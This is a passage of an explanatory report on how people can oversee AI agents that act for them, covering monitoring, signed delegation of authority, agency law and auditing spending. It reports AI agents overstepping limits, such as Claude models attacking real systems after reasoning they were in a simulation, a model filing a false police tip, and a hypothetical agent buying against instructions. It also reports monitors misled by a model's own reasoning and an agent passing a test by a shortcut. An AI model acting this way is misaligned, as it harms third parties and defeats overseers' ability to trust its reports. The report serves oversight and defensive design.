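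Searching in stages saves work, but the search misses an incident if any stage misses it. If the first stage passes on 95 per cent of incidents and the second recognises 80 per cent of those it receives, the search finds 76 per cent. Anthropic's wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. The people who designed the search also knew what those four looked like, so a better test would be to plant artificial incidents of other kinds, as was done with the fake orders in the approval queue.

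The research group's archive is small enough to search by hand if the records for each purchase refer to one another. If the same order number appears on the request, the invoice, the payment and the delivery log, a researcher can start from any of them and find the others. Shi and DiFranzo would make such an identifier available to outsiders as well. A colleague or customer affected by an agent's action often hasn't seen the request behind it and needs some way to identify the action.

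### A checker that does not rely on the agent's account

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to its Claude models mistaking real systems for part of a simulated exercise. It therefore considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment (how far they behave as their developers intend). It based this on the reasoning the models had written as they worked. In September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they had said. It now thought they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks even when this could cause harm.

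Researchers could take this second look because the traces had been stored. They could show parts of them to the model again, or change a detail and rerun the model from that point. In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. When researchers later showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident by itself, the copies judged that 79 per cent of them came from real systems.

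In another experiment, the researchers added stronger evidence that the target was real. At one point in the trace, the model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent. It still went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns, as often as before. A principal who relied on the model's stated doubts to predict its actions would have been misled.

The traces do not establish what the model believed during the original run. Reruns show what a model tends to do, and tools for interpreting its internal activity provided only weak evidence. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about such questions. Records are much better evidence of what an agent did than of why, so a principal should be wary of any conclusion that depends on the agent's motives.

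Automated checkers can also rely too much on the agent's account. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reviews traces after the event would have caught the incidents. In the Mythos 5 trace, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of actions, because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent.

But a monitor that can't see the model's reasoning can also miss harm. In one incident involving an unreleased research model, the monitor would probably have raised no alarm if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. The actions alone triggered no flags, perhaps because it was hard to tell from the trace that they had hurt anybody. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would probably have caught both incidents, at roughly twice the cost.

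Evidence from outside the trace would help more. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar pressed for evidence other than transcripts. It noted that Mythos 5 had recognised that its action would be a real attack if the environment were real, and had then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Network logs could have shown that the model was reaching real systems, regardless of what it wrote. For the research group, the equivalent evidence would be the seller's usage log and a count of the files.

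A second opinion may not be independent. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checker with the same model, context and evidence as the agent can share its blind spots. A human reviewer may have the same problem if the agent wrote the summary they read. In the group's case, somebody who approves the licence for 50,000 images after reading the agent's report has checked very little. They could check the number independently by counting the files.

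Anthropic has tried several kinds of reviewer. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked it to check a draft of the company's August risk report. In 24 minutes, the model produced three criticisms, which Anthropic published and called fair. The model opened its review by acknowledging that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. The Next Web notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so.

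METR's investigation of the security incidents comes closer to an independent check. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. It runs for eight weeks at first, with an option to extend. METR's involvement was useful before its investigation produced any results, because gathering transcripts for METR exposed the set that Anthropic had missed.

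### Patrols and alarms

Even complete records are useless if nobody has a reason to check them. Anthropic started its search because another company had disclosed a failure. The first two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Rep. Casar's office wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in the US Congress, which delegates a great deal to government agencies and appears to spend little time checking them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that Congress had chosen a kind of oversight that takes less effort, rather than neglecting oversight altogether. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators check a sample of what agencies do for violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups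 the means to inspect an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and legislators step in when somebody complains.

McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. On patrol, legislators spend much of their time on decisions that have harmed nobody, and they miss many harmful ones because they see only a sample. With alarms, the people affected do most of the watching and bear much of the cost, and legislators can concentrate on cases that somebody cares about. When a law is vague, complaints also give legislators particular cases in which to decide what they meant.

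Suppose that one of the group's 120 routine purchases never arrives. Checking ten purchases at random costs 100 dollars and has an 8 per cent chance of including the missing one. The researcher waiting for the data will notice without any check and can report it at almost no cost. For this kind of fault, the group should spend its money on making complaints easy rather than on checking more purchases.

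Alarms fail when nobody notices the harm. If the agent rents processor time that no experiment uses, researchers still get what they asked for, so no one complains. The same is true if the agent pays $50 for something that costs $40 elsewhere. The affected person may also not know that an agent was involved. These harms require patrols, with the sample sizes worked out earlier.

Alarms can also fail to reach anyone. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a police web page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used its form to submit an invented sighting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out purchases, logins and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. The website sent an email about the tip, but it ended up in spam.

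Anthropic and the police each had a record of the tip, but neither knew about it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September. The police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, and then found it in their own files, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Detection took 72 days, and the police, who were told nine days later, called the delay "unacceptable". They had not acted on the tip, so the practical harm was small, but a more convincing one could have taken up detectives' time for weeks before anyone discovered it was false.

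Another objection is that people who raise alarms have their own interests. A seller who lost an order has a reason to complain about the agent's choice, while a seller who overcharged the group has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose the group receives complaints about twelve purchases in a month, ten sound and two useless. Investigating them at 10 dollars each costs 120 dollars and uncovers 100 dollars of waste. The sellers who complain most will also get the most attention. In government, biased complaints can delay an agency that has done nothing wrong.

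In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) observed that scholars disagreed about delegation partly because some assumed that officials would always use their expertise to mislead legislators, while others assumed that oversight was enough to control them. Whether oversight that relies on alarms is enough depends largely on who raises them and what they can show. A complaint deserves more weight if the person making it would lose something by making a false one, or if it comes with evidence that overseers can check in a minute, such as a broken download link.

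The research group needs both methods and a named person to receive the complaints. If five researchers share responsibility for the agent, complaints may go uninvestigated because each researcher reasonably expects another to look into them.

### Power to correct what the check finds

An alarm does not fix a problem by itself. Hall and Miler (2008) note that, even with good complaint procedures, individual legislators sometimes have to decide to intervene, and that researchers knew much less about those decisions than about the procedures.

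The group can correct a mistake only if it finds the mistake in time and someone with the authority to act is available. The seller of the licence may allow cancellation within two weeks, but a check on the twentieth day comes too late to recover the money. Or suppose a staff member discovers that every routine order is useless, but only the head of the group can suspend the payment account, and the head is away for a week. The agent will waste another 1,400 dollars during that week even though the group knows about the fault.

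Anthropic did have the power to stop. It halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found traces with possible internet access. In October, after the false police tip and other unwanted actions on real websites, it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. It had already used the same power in April, when faults in its training environments were appearing faster than staff could deal with them. It froze changes to the environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of them for various problems, and returned the flagged ones to use only once they had been repaired.

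Stopping an agent prevents further harm but does not reverse what it has already done, so Shi and DiFranzo do not count a simple retry as recovery. If an agent sends a message to the wrong person, resending it to the right one does not repair the mistake. Similarly, restoring a deleted file does not recall a message sent in the meantime. They also want people affected by an agent's action to be able to challenge it and obtain a remedy, even if they never used the agent.

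### What developers document

Outsiders can't easily tell whether many agents come with all of this. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mainly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded whether each document clearly showed a given function, showed it only in part, left it unclear or showed that it was absent.

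| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces or monitoring | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A route to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(One further document fell outside the question in the validation and recovery rows.) The large "partial" column matters as much as the small numbers beside it, because many documents mention review, rollback or feedback without explaining what evidence the reviewer receives, which effects a user can undo or who answers a complaint. The only clear way to challenge an action came from general work on designing AI systems that people can contest, not from a document about a working agent.

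These figures cover only what outsiders can read. A company may have controls that it does not publish, so the audit cannot show how many agents lack them. It also cannot show whether the documented controls work. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their technical detail rather than as a representative sample, and only one person did the coding, so agreement between coders could not be measured.

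The kind of document may explain part of the pattern, because a research paper is much more likely to need a description of an agent's tools than of a complaints procedure. But the 17 other documents show much the same imbalance. Nine clearly cover traces, one covers independent validation, one covers a route to challenge, and none covers recovery. A provider's documentation will therefore probably explain how a buyer such as the research group can see what the agent did, but the group will have to ask about validation, recovery and routes to challenge.

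### A result that carries its own proof

The principal can do without most of these arrangements when the result contains everything needed to check it. For example, an AI model might prove a mathematical conjecture and write the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

A proof in Lean consists of an exact statement and a series of steps written so that a computer can check them. A small program called the kernel verifies that each step follows from the axioms of mathematics and earlier steps. If the whole proof passes, the statement is proved. A mathematician who doubts the result can run the check on another computer, as often as needed, without trusting the model or reading its reasoning.

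Most of the conditions for verification on demand then become much easier to meet. Nobody needs a complete record of how the model worked, because failed attempts do not weaken a valid proof. If somebody alters the file, it either fails the check or is still a proof of whatever it now states. Neither the model's account of its work nor anyone's interest in the outcome affects the kernel's check. People only have to keep the file and a working copy of the checker.

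The certificate does not show that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians meant. Suppose somebody formalises a theorem about numbers and mistakenly requires the number to be both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it counts as true, and the kernel will accept a valid but useless proof. A person therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. The reader should also have Lean list the axioms the proof depends on, since the list will reveal any step the author left unfinished.

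Most delegated work has no such certificate because nobody can define success exactly in advance. The instruction "Buy what the experiments need", for example, has no formal version. Software comes closer because a program can have automatic tests, but these cover only the cases somebody thought of, so a program that passes 200 tests may still fail on another input.

The other obstacle is that the facts to be verified usually lie outside the result. If the seller publishes a hash of the data set, the group can compare it with the hash of its own copy of the 50,000 images in a few minutes at most. If the two match, the group almost certainly received exactly those files. But no calculation on the files can establish that the scans came from real patients or that the diagnoses attached to them are correct. For that, the group has to rely on the hospitals' records and on people who can judge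 them.

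## Proving that an action was authorised

A matching hash can prove that the research group received the seller's 50,000 images, but not that anyone in the group authorised the purchase. Proving authorisation requires showing that the agent placed the order, that it was acting for this group, and that the order was within the limits of its task. Each condition can fail separately. A fraudster's program may have posed as the agent, the provider may have mixed up two customers, or the right agent may have bought something it was only allowed to look for.

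### One purchase and three records

Suppose a researcher tells the agent to find a licence for lung CT scans costing up to 4,000 dollars, but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. When the researcher's group disputes the payment, the seller produces an order placed through the group's account, the agent's provider produces the instruction not to buy, and the payment company produces the charge. All three records can be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes the same dispute over a shirt costing less than 30 dollars.

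| Company | What it can verify | What it cannot verify alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's provider | The instruction and the agent's steps | Which limits reached the seller |
| Seller | The account, the goods and the price | Whether the instruction allowed a purchase |
| Payment company | The account, the amount and the payee | What the agent's task was |

The seller doesn't receive the user's instructions from the provider. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on somebody's account without knowing the password. The user approves the program once, and it receives an access token, a piece of data that it presents whenever it uses the account. If the researcher approved the agent in March, the token may still work in May, when the instruction forbids buying. The seller sees a valid token and completes the sale because the restriction never left the provider's computers.

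According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is present to give consent and that one program connects to one service. Agents often act long after the person has left, and they may use several services for a single task. Developers who don't adapt OAuth end up either letting the agent reuse the person's token or giving it a permanent key with broad powers. In both cases, a seller can't tell what the agent was allowed to do on a particular occasion.

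Luitel proposes giving each task a random reference number that would accompany every request and appear in every company's records. An investigator could then find all the records for the same task. Having the number does not by itself authorise an action, so the provider would also sign a statement of who approved the task, which agent received it and what the limits were. The seller would check the proposed purchase against that statement before taking payment.

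### Signing the delegation

A digital signature makes such a statement hard to forge. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the statement. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes adding signed delegation to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, a related standard that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another company. The sign-in company already issues a token that identifies the user. The proposal adds a token that identifies the agent and a delegation token, signed by the user, that states what the agent may do and contains hashes of the other two. A seller that trusts the sign-in company can check all three tokens before accepting an order. If a fraudster attaches the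 group's delegation token to another agent, the hashes won't match.

The agent's token can also describe what the agent cannot do. In one of the proposal's examples, a physician's agent logs in to a medical portal that treats it as a physician. The agent can read only text, so it writes a diagnosis without using a specialist's video assessment, and nobody notices its standard warning that it may not have used all the information. If the token had described this limitation, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

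The delegation token should also include an expiry time or an address where the seller can check whether the user has revoked the token. Suppose the group issues a token for 30 days and revokes it after 10. A seller that checks for revocation will refuse the next order, but one that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept orders for another 20 days. At 200 dollars a day for routine purchases, that could cost the group 4,000 dollars.

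The proposal has drawbacks. The user may have to sign in separately at every service the agent uses, and the sign-in company can see which services those are. South and colleagues also consider credentials that a seller can verify without going through a central company. These reveal less about the user, but developers would have to do more work to make expiry and revocation reliable.

### From a signed limit to a payment

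Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies the same idea to purchases. Google announced it in September 2025, and working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, are taking over its development. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the authorisation into a checkout mandate, which shows the seller what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which shows the payment companies what it may spend. Either mandate can be open, setting limits for a future order, or closed, approving one particular order.

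If the researcher is present, they can approve the final order directly. If the agent is to buy while the researcher is away, the process works as follows:

1. The agent drafts open mandates from the request, for example for one licence for lung CT scans, from either of two sellers, for no more than 4,000 dollars.
2. A trusted screen shows the researcher these limits, and the researcher approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. Ordinary code must run this screen, because a language model might misstate what the researcher is signing. The mandates include the agent's public key, so other agents can't use them.
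3. The agent puts together an order, and the seller signs its contents and price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order. They contain a hash of what the seller signed.
5. The company that holds the group's payment details checks the payment mandates against the limits and issues a payment token.
6. The seller checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets every limit in the checkout mandate. The seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to the order.
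7. The seller and the processor return signed receipts.

If anyone changes the price or the goods after the third step, the hash will no longer match. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 can work with, also requires the checkout mandate to contain the seller's signature. The signature on the mandate then covers the seller's signature too, which makes it harder for either side to produce a different version of the order later.

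In the dispute over the CT scans, the researcher would not have signed a mandate to buy, so a seller following AP2 would have had to refuse the order. A seller that still accepted an ordinary access token would have gone ahead with the sale. The protection therefore depends on the seller as well as on the agent's provider.

AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent can reasonably finish the task. A sample mandate for a pair of trainers in the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lasts one hour. The main specification doesn't include a procedure for revoking a mandate early, so a buyer who changes their mind after ten minutes may need another way to stop the purchase, such as blocking the card.

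For the 120 routine purchases, the group could sign one payment mandate that allows up to 50 dollars per order, 6,000 dollars in total and 120 uses. To enforce the total, somebody has to count the earlier payments. If the agent could use two cards from companies that didn't share their counts, each company might approve 6,000 dollars. Limiting the mandate to one card avoids this. Limiting what the agent buys is harder, because AP2's current rule for listing permitted items doesn't allow the agent to split the list across several orders. The group would probably need a separate checkout mandate for each order whose contents it wanted to fix in advance.

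### What a valid mandate leaves open

The AP2 documentation describes signed mandates as proof of the user's intent, but a signature proves only that the holder of a key approved certain limits. A mandate for "lung scans" would not prevent the earlier mix-up between CT scans and X-rays. The seller, the price and the goods would all meet the limits, so the purchase would pass every check even though the group had bought the wrong images.

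To catch such misunderstandings, AP2 has the agent repeat back its interpretation of the user's request before the user approves. This works only if the researcher notices that "lung scans" includes X-rays, and approval fatigue makes that less likely.

Turning an instruction into exact rules creates a similar risk. In an example from South and colleagues, a user lets an agent work on a project's folders but not on any financial ones. A language model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, which the user reviews. If the model leaves out a financial folder with an unusual name, the user may not notice, especially if the list is long. South and colleagues would therefore have ordinary software enforce limits on files, accounts and other resources, and would treat the task description only as guidance.

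A valid mandate can't show that the agent chose well, either. The licence that duplicates a free public collection would pass every check.

AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign the mandate with its own key instead of the user's, if the companies checking the mandate trust that provider. The user then doesn't have to manage a key, but the evidence that the researcher approved the purchase comes from the provider. In a dispute with the provider, the group would be better off with a mandate signed with the group's key.

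### When an agent hires another agent

Suppose the purchasing agent, A, hires agent B to search for lung scans, and B hires agent C to inspect samples. The group has authorised A to spend 4,000 dollars. A authorises B to spend 300 of this on the search, and B authorises C to spend 100 of that on samples. If each grant of authority is signed and includes a hash of the previous grant, a company selling samples to C can trace C's authority back to the group and check that nobody passed on more authority than they had. If the group excluded a seller, C may not buy from that seller even if B forgot to repeat the exclusion.

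Checking one chain is not enough to prevent overspending. A could authorise B to spend 2,500 dollars and another agent, D, to spend the same. Each grant is below the 4,000-dollar limit, but together they come to 5,000. A seller dealing with B has no reason to know about D, so somebody has to track the total across all the grants.

Such chains are still mostly a proposal. *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format that carries a verifiable chain of delegation, and AP2's current specification does not cover delegation between agents. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent should restate its limits in a precise form. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it understands this as permission to read two columns of one data set, and the user or the project-management agent approves that interpretation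 before work begins.

The meaning of a request can change as it is passed on, even if every signature is valid. If each handover has a 5 per cent chance of distorting the request, three handovers, from the group to A to B to C, have a 14 per cent chance of distorting it at least once. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents which carry out any request that doesn't break a clear rule will pass small misunderstandings down a long chain. They want agents to recognise when a request is ambiguous and question it or ask a person, even if it looks harmless.

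A may also have to rely on B to check C's work, because A has no dealings with C and sees only what B passes on. Suppose C misjudges one image in ten, and B finds four out of five of these errors and has C correct them. Then 2 per cent of the judgements that reach A are wrong. If B stops checking to save money, the error rate rises to 10 per cent, but B's report may look the same.

A can test whether B is still checking the images by rechecking some of them itself. In a random sample of 30, A would find three or more errors about 59 per cent of the time if B had stopped checking, but about 2 per cent of the time if B was still checking. This assumes that A can recognise the errors, which is doubtful if A runs on the same model as B and C.

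Certification by a third party gives A evidence that doesn't come from B. An independent laboratory could test C on scans with known diagnoses and sign a certificate stating C's version and error rate. A could check the signature directly and refuse to let B hire an uncertified agent. But the certificate would only describe C's performance in the test, and C could still have skipped half the images in this job. The certificate would also stop being reliable evidence once C's provider changed the model. If C's provider pays for the test and can choose among laboratories, the laboratories have a reason to be lenient. A would still need to check a sample of C's work.

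### What agency law requires

Section 8.12 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US common law, requires agents to keep records of the money they receive and pay out, and to render an account to the principal. It also prohibits them from mixing the principal's property with anyone else's or making it look like their own.

Keeping property separate makes the records easier to check. If the agent's provider pays for a thousand customers' orders from one account and 50 dollars goes missing, the group may be unable to tell whether the money was its own. If the agent instead uses an account that holds only the group's money, the group can compare the balance with the month's 121 purchases.

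Kolt discusses an agent's related duty to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal about facts that matter. If the two later disagree, the agent has to show that it disclosed enough. Under the Restatement, an agent may normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents. An exception applies in emergencies when the agent can't reach the principal. The agent remains responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The group could state in the purchasing agent's mandate whether the agent may hire others and for what.

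Kolt draws on agency law for principles to govern AI agents, without claiming that it applies to them directly. The Restatement requires an agent to be a person or an organisation with legal capacity, so software can't owe a legal agent's duties. Those duties still fit AI agents fairly well as principles. The trace already supplies detailed records, and the duty to inform suggests what the agent should report without being asked.

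In Kolt's view, the law falls short mainly when it relies on what an agent knows or fears. A court can ask whether a human agent knew about a conflict of interest and kept quiet, but researchers have no settled way to establish what an AI agent "knows", so it is hard to tell whether it withheld anything. Fines and a damaged reputation may not deter an AI agent either. Kolt also leaves open whether an AI subagent should report only to the agent that hired it or to the human principal as well. If it reports only to the hiring agent, the principal may never learn that the subagent found a problem.

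Someone else therefore has to answer for the agent. Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it. The provider would often be liable for a fault in the model. If liability depended on control alone, a company could reduce its liability by controlling its agents less. In the meantime, the group can write the duty to account into its contract with the provider by requiring a separate payment account and a monthly statement that links each payment to a mandate.

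Under the agency law doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can also be responsible for an act it never authorised, if a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent had permission. South and colleagues note that it is unclear how courts will apply this to AI agents. They also cite a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. A mandate that the seller has to check would make such disputes easier to settle. A seller that had seen a limit of 4,000 dollars could hardly claim that it reasonably believed the agent could spend 6,000.

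### The US bill and the EU rules

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, in the US Senate on 21 July 2026. According to Luitel, it covers agents that have authority to act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way, and would generally require them to record their actions in real time. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. When Luitel wrote in August, the Act was still a bill and imposed no duties.

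Luitel objects that the bill would not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the records of the other companies involved. In the dispute over the CT scans, even if the agent's provider kept perfect records, the group would be unable to connect them to the seller's. NIST's existing work has a similar gap. Its draft concept paper of February 2026 starts with agents that operate inside an organisation and leaves out those from untrusted outside sources, which is what the group's agent would be to a seller.

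The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically (Article 12) and to allow effective human oversight while in use (Article 14). These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

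People disagree about how closely humans would have to oversee an agent to comply with the Act. *Article 14 at runtime*, a user's post on a European Commission forum, argues that the system should record a decision and a reason for every consequential action. An agent might have permission to read, export and delete data, and each action could look harmless even though the sequence amounts to theft. The post promotes a software tool and is weak evidence of what the law requires. It concedes that the Act doesn't prescribe a technical design.

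In the comments below the post, Remy Wehrung replied that the more basic question was why anyone had given one agent all three permissions. Henri Sirkkavaara answered that outsiders would have only the company's word that the permissions were justified unless there was a record of what the agent did with them. An investigator would therefore want both the mandate and the log. An agent that buys computing and data probably falls outside the high-risk category, so the research group would have to secure the mandate and the log through its contract with the provider.

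## Judging whether delegated resources were spent well

To judge whether authorised and fully recorded spending was also worthwhile, the research group has to look at the prices, what its researchers got out of the purchases, and whether the work was worth doing. Public auditors face the same problem with taxpayers' money, and they assess each of these questions separately.

### Four separate findings

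Auditors of public spending first establish whether the money was spent according to the rules. They then report on economy (buying inputs at a fair price), efficiency (getting enough output from them) and effectiveness (whether the output served its purpose).

Suppose all 120 routine purchases in one month are for processor time at 2 dollars an hour, so the 6,000 dollars buy 3,000 hours. Every order is within the limits and goes to an approved seller, but other approved sellers charge 1.80 dollars an hour for the same processors. The researchers use only 2,400 of the hours, on 40 experiments of 60 hours each. Ten of the experiments are useless because they analyse X-rays when the researchers needed CT scans.

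| Finding | In the example | Loss | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the rules | Yes | 0 dollars | Mandate, orders and payments |
| Fair price | 2.00 dollars an hour instead of 1.80 | 600 dollars | Other sellers' prices on the same day |
| Enough output | 600 of 3,000 hours idle | 1,080 dollars | Seller's usage log and the group's list of jobs |
| Served the purpose | 10 of 40 experiments useless | 1,080 dollars | Original request and the researchers' assessment |

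The last two rows value each hour at 1.80 dollars, so they don't count the overpayment twice. Altogether the group lost 2,760 dollars that month, or 46 per cent of the money, though an auditor who checked only whether the group followed the rules would have found nothing wrong. Because of the losses, the 30 useful experiments cost 200 dollars each instead of 108.

A single score for the month wouldn't show who needs to fix each problem. The agent was responsible for choosing the expensive seller. But if the researchers asked for "lung scans" without saying which kind, they share the blame for the useless experiments, and the agent may have ordered the idle hours for a job that somebody later cancelled.

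The evidence also arrives at different times. The group can check the limits within a day, and the prices too if somebody saved the other sellers' offers, since a price looked up in May is poor evidence of what processors cost in March. Usage takes a few weeks to show. The group may not know whether a data set served its purpose until the experiment in November.

Agents can buy information without using it, so usage deserves more attention than it usually gets. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a simulated store of medical data in which AI agents look for drug targets, the model Haiku 4.5 bought experiments in 18 of the 40 episodes where it could. Its code referred to a result in only 11 of those 18. The model may have read the other results without using them in code, so the purchases weren't necessarily wasted, but a principal would want to know what they were for.

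### What to compare the spending with

The group needs a baseline to judge whether the money was spent well. Thirty useful experiments for 6,000 dollars is a good return if a human buyer would have managed 20, but a poor one if a standing order with the cheapest seller would have supported 40. Last month's figures are the easiest baseline to get, but the experiments may have been different. A simple fixed rule is often better, because the group can write it down in advance and work out what following the rule would have bought.

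Such a rule can be hard to beat. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five AI agents each run a simulated business with 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan in cash for 180 simulated days. Four of the five did worse than an ordinary rule for reordering stock that used no language model. Comparing an agent's final assets with its starting cash would show whether it had made money, but not that the rule could have made more.

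The research group can't rerun March with a different buyer, the way a simulation can rerun the same 180 days, so its baseline will be an estimate. Such estimates are much more accurate for totals than for single decisions. Shi and colleagues built their model of customer demand from real sales records and tested it on eight later weeks at 67 machines. The predicted total was within 0.7 per cent of actual sales, but the errors for individual machines in individual weeks added up to 47 per cent of sales. The group may likewise know roughly what 6,000 dollars of processor time should yield, but have almost no idea what one 50-dollar order should yield.

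Reviewers also need to be careful about what they count as a result. *AutoVend* values unsold stock at the price the agent paid until the stock expires, so an agent that filled the warehouse with drinks that didn't sell would show little loss for weeks. The same problem arises when a group lists an unused data set in its accounts at 4,000 dollars.

### What a record of conduct adds

Even with a good baseline, one result is weak evidence of how well the agent chose, because results depend partly on chance. Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) shows that a further signal is worth using if it contains information about the agent's conduct that the result does not, which is now called the informativeness principle.

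Let *x* be the result and *y* the further signal. A principal can write a better contract by using *y* as well as *x* if the probability of *y*, given *x*, depends even slightly on what the agent did. Otherwise, *y* is useless. The agent's own summary of the result is useless because it repeats what the group already knows. A record that the agent compared prices is useful, and so is some information about events the agent didn't control. For example, if processor prices rose by 30 per cent for everybody in March, a high bill is weaker evidence of careless buying.

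Holmström's proof is about how to pay an agent and assumes the signal is free, so the group still has to decide whether the evidence is worth collecting. But the same condition determines whether a signal should change anyone's opinion of the agent. Suppose the group starts with even odds that the agent used good judgement on a purchase, and that good judgement leads to success 60 per cent of the time and poor judgement 40 per cent. A success multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, which raises the probability of good judgement from 50 to 60 per cent.

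Now suppose a record that the agent compared prices exists in 90 per cent of cases of good judgement and 30 per cent of cases of poor judgement. Finding one multiplies the odds of good judgement by 3, which by itself raises the probability to 75 per cent. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, a success and a record together multiply the odds by 4.5 and give about 82 per cent. The other combinations work the same way.

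| Probability of good judgement | Record of comparison | No record |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase succeeded | 82% | 18% |
| Purchase failed | 67% | 9% |

A failed purchase with a record is much better evidence of good judgement than a successful purchase without one. A group that rewarded only success would reward the second purchase and not the first.

Independence here means that, for a given quality of judgement, having the record makes success neither more nor less likely. That may well be false. In the extreme case, comparing prices is the only reason good judgement leads to success more often. Once the group has found the record, the success is no further evidence of good judgement, and the probability stays at 75 per cent. The group should therefore prefer different kinds of evidence, such as the seller's usage log, to several records of the same comparison.

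### When the record becomes a target

The record is informative only because agents with poor judgement seldom produce it. Suppose the provider learns that customers look for a price comparison and trains the agent to attach one to every order. If the comparison then appears in 80 per cent of cases of poor judgement and still in 90 per cent of cases of good judgement, the files will look better than before, but finding a comparison will raise the probability of good judgement only from 50 to 53 per cent.

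The group can recover some of the information by checking the record against its sources, since a copied template won't contain prices that the sellers can confirm for that day. The prospect of random audits also gives the provider a reason to make the agent do the comparison. Still, the group can more easily confirm that the agent looked up four prices than that it chose the right four products.

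Holmström and Milgrom analysed the more general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). When an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, a strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may stop teaching anything the test leaves out.

Suppose the purchasing agent can take ten steps per order. Each of the first five steps it spends comparing prices saves 1 dollar, and each further step saves 20 cents. Each of the first five steps it spends checking that the product suits the experiment avoids 2 dollars of waste, but nobody measures this. Five steps on each task are worth 15 dollars to the group. If the agent is judged only on price savings, it will spend all ten steps comparing prices. The measured savings then rise from 5 dollars to 6, while the total benefit falls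 from 15 dollars to 6.

Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed payment can then be better than a reward for results, even when the results are easy to measure. They also suggested giving tasks that are easy to measure to one agent and the rest to another. For example, the group could let one agent find the lowest price for a product that a researcher or another agent has already chosen.

An AI agent may not care about the reward, but training can introduce the same distortion. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) notes that the quality of an agent's analysis is harder to measure consistently than the accuracy of its final answer. A developer who trains agents on accuracy alone is therefore like the school that pays for test scores.

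### Right results from wrong methods, and the reverse

Passi and Singh describe a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average speed for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used one fly's speed to represent the whole group. By chance that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the number.

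The answer was right, but that is poor evidence that the method will work on the next data set. If a single fly comes close enough to the average one time in four, the shortcut will pass one test in four, but it will pass five different tests less than once in a thousand times. Tests on new data can therefore expose a bad method without anyone reading the trace. This doesn't work for a purchase the group makes only once, because there are no new data to test it on.

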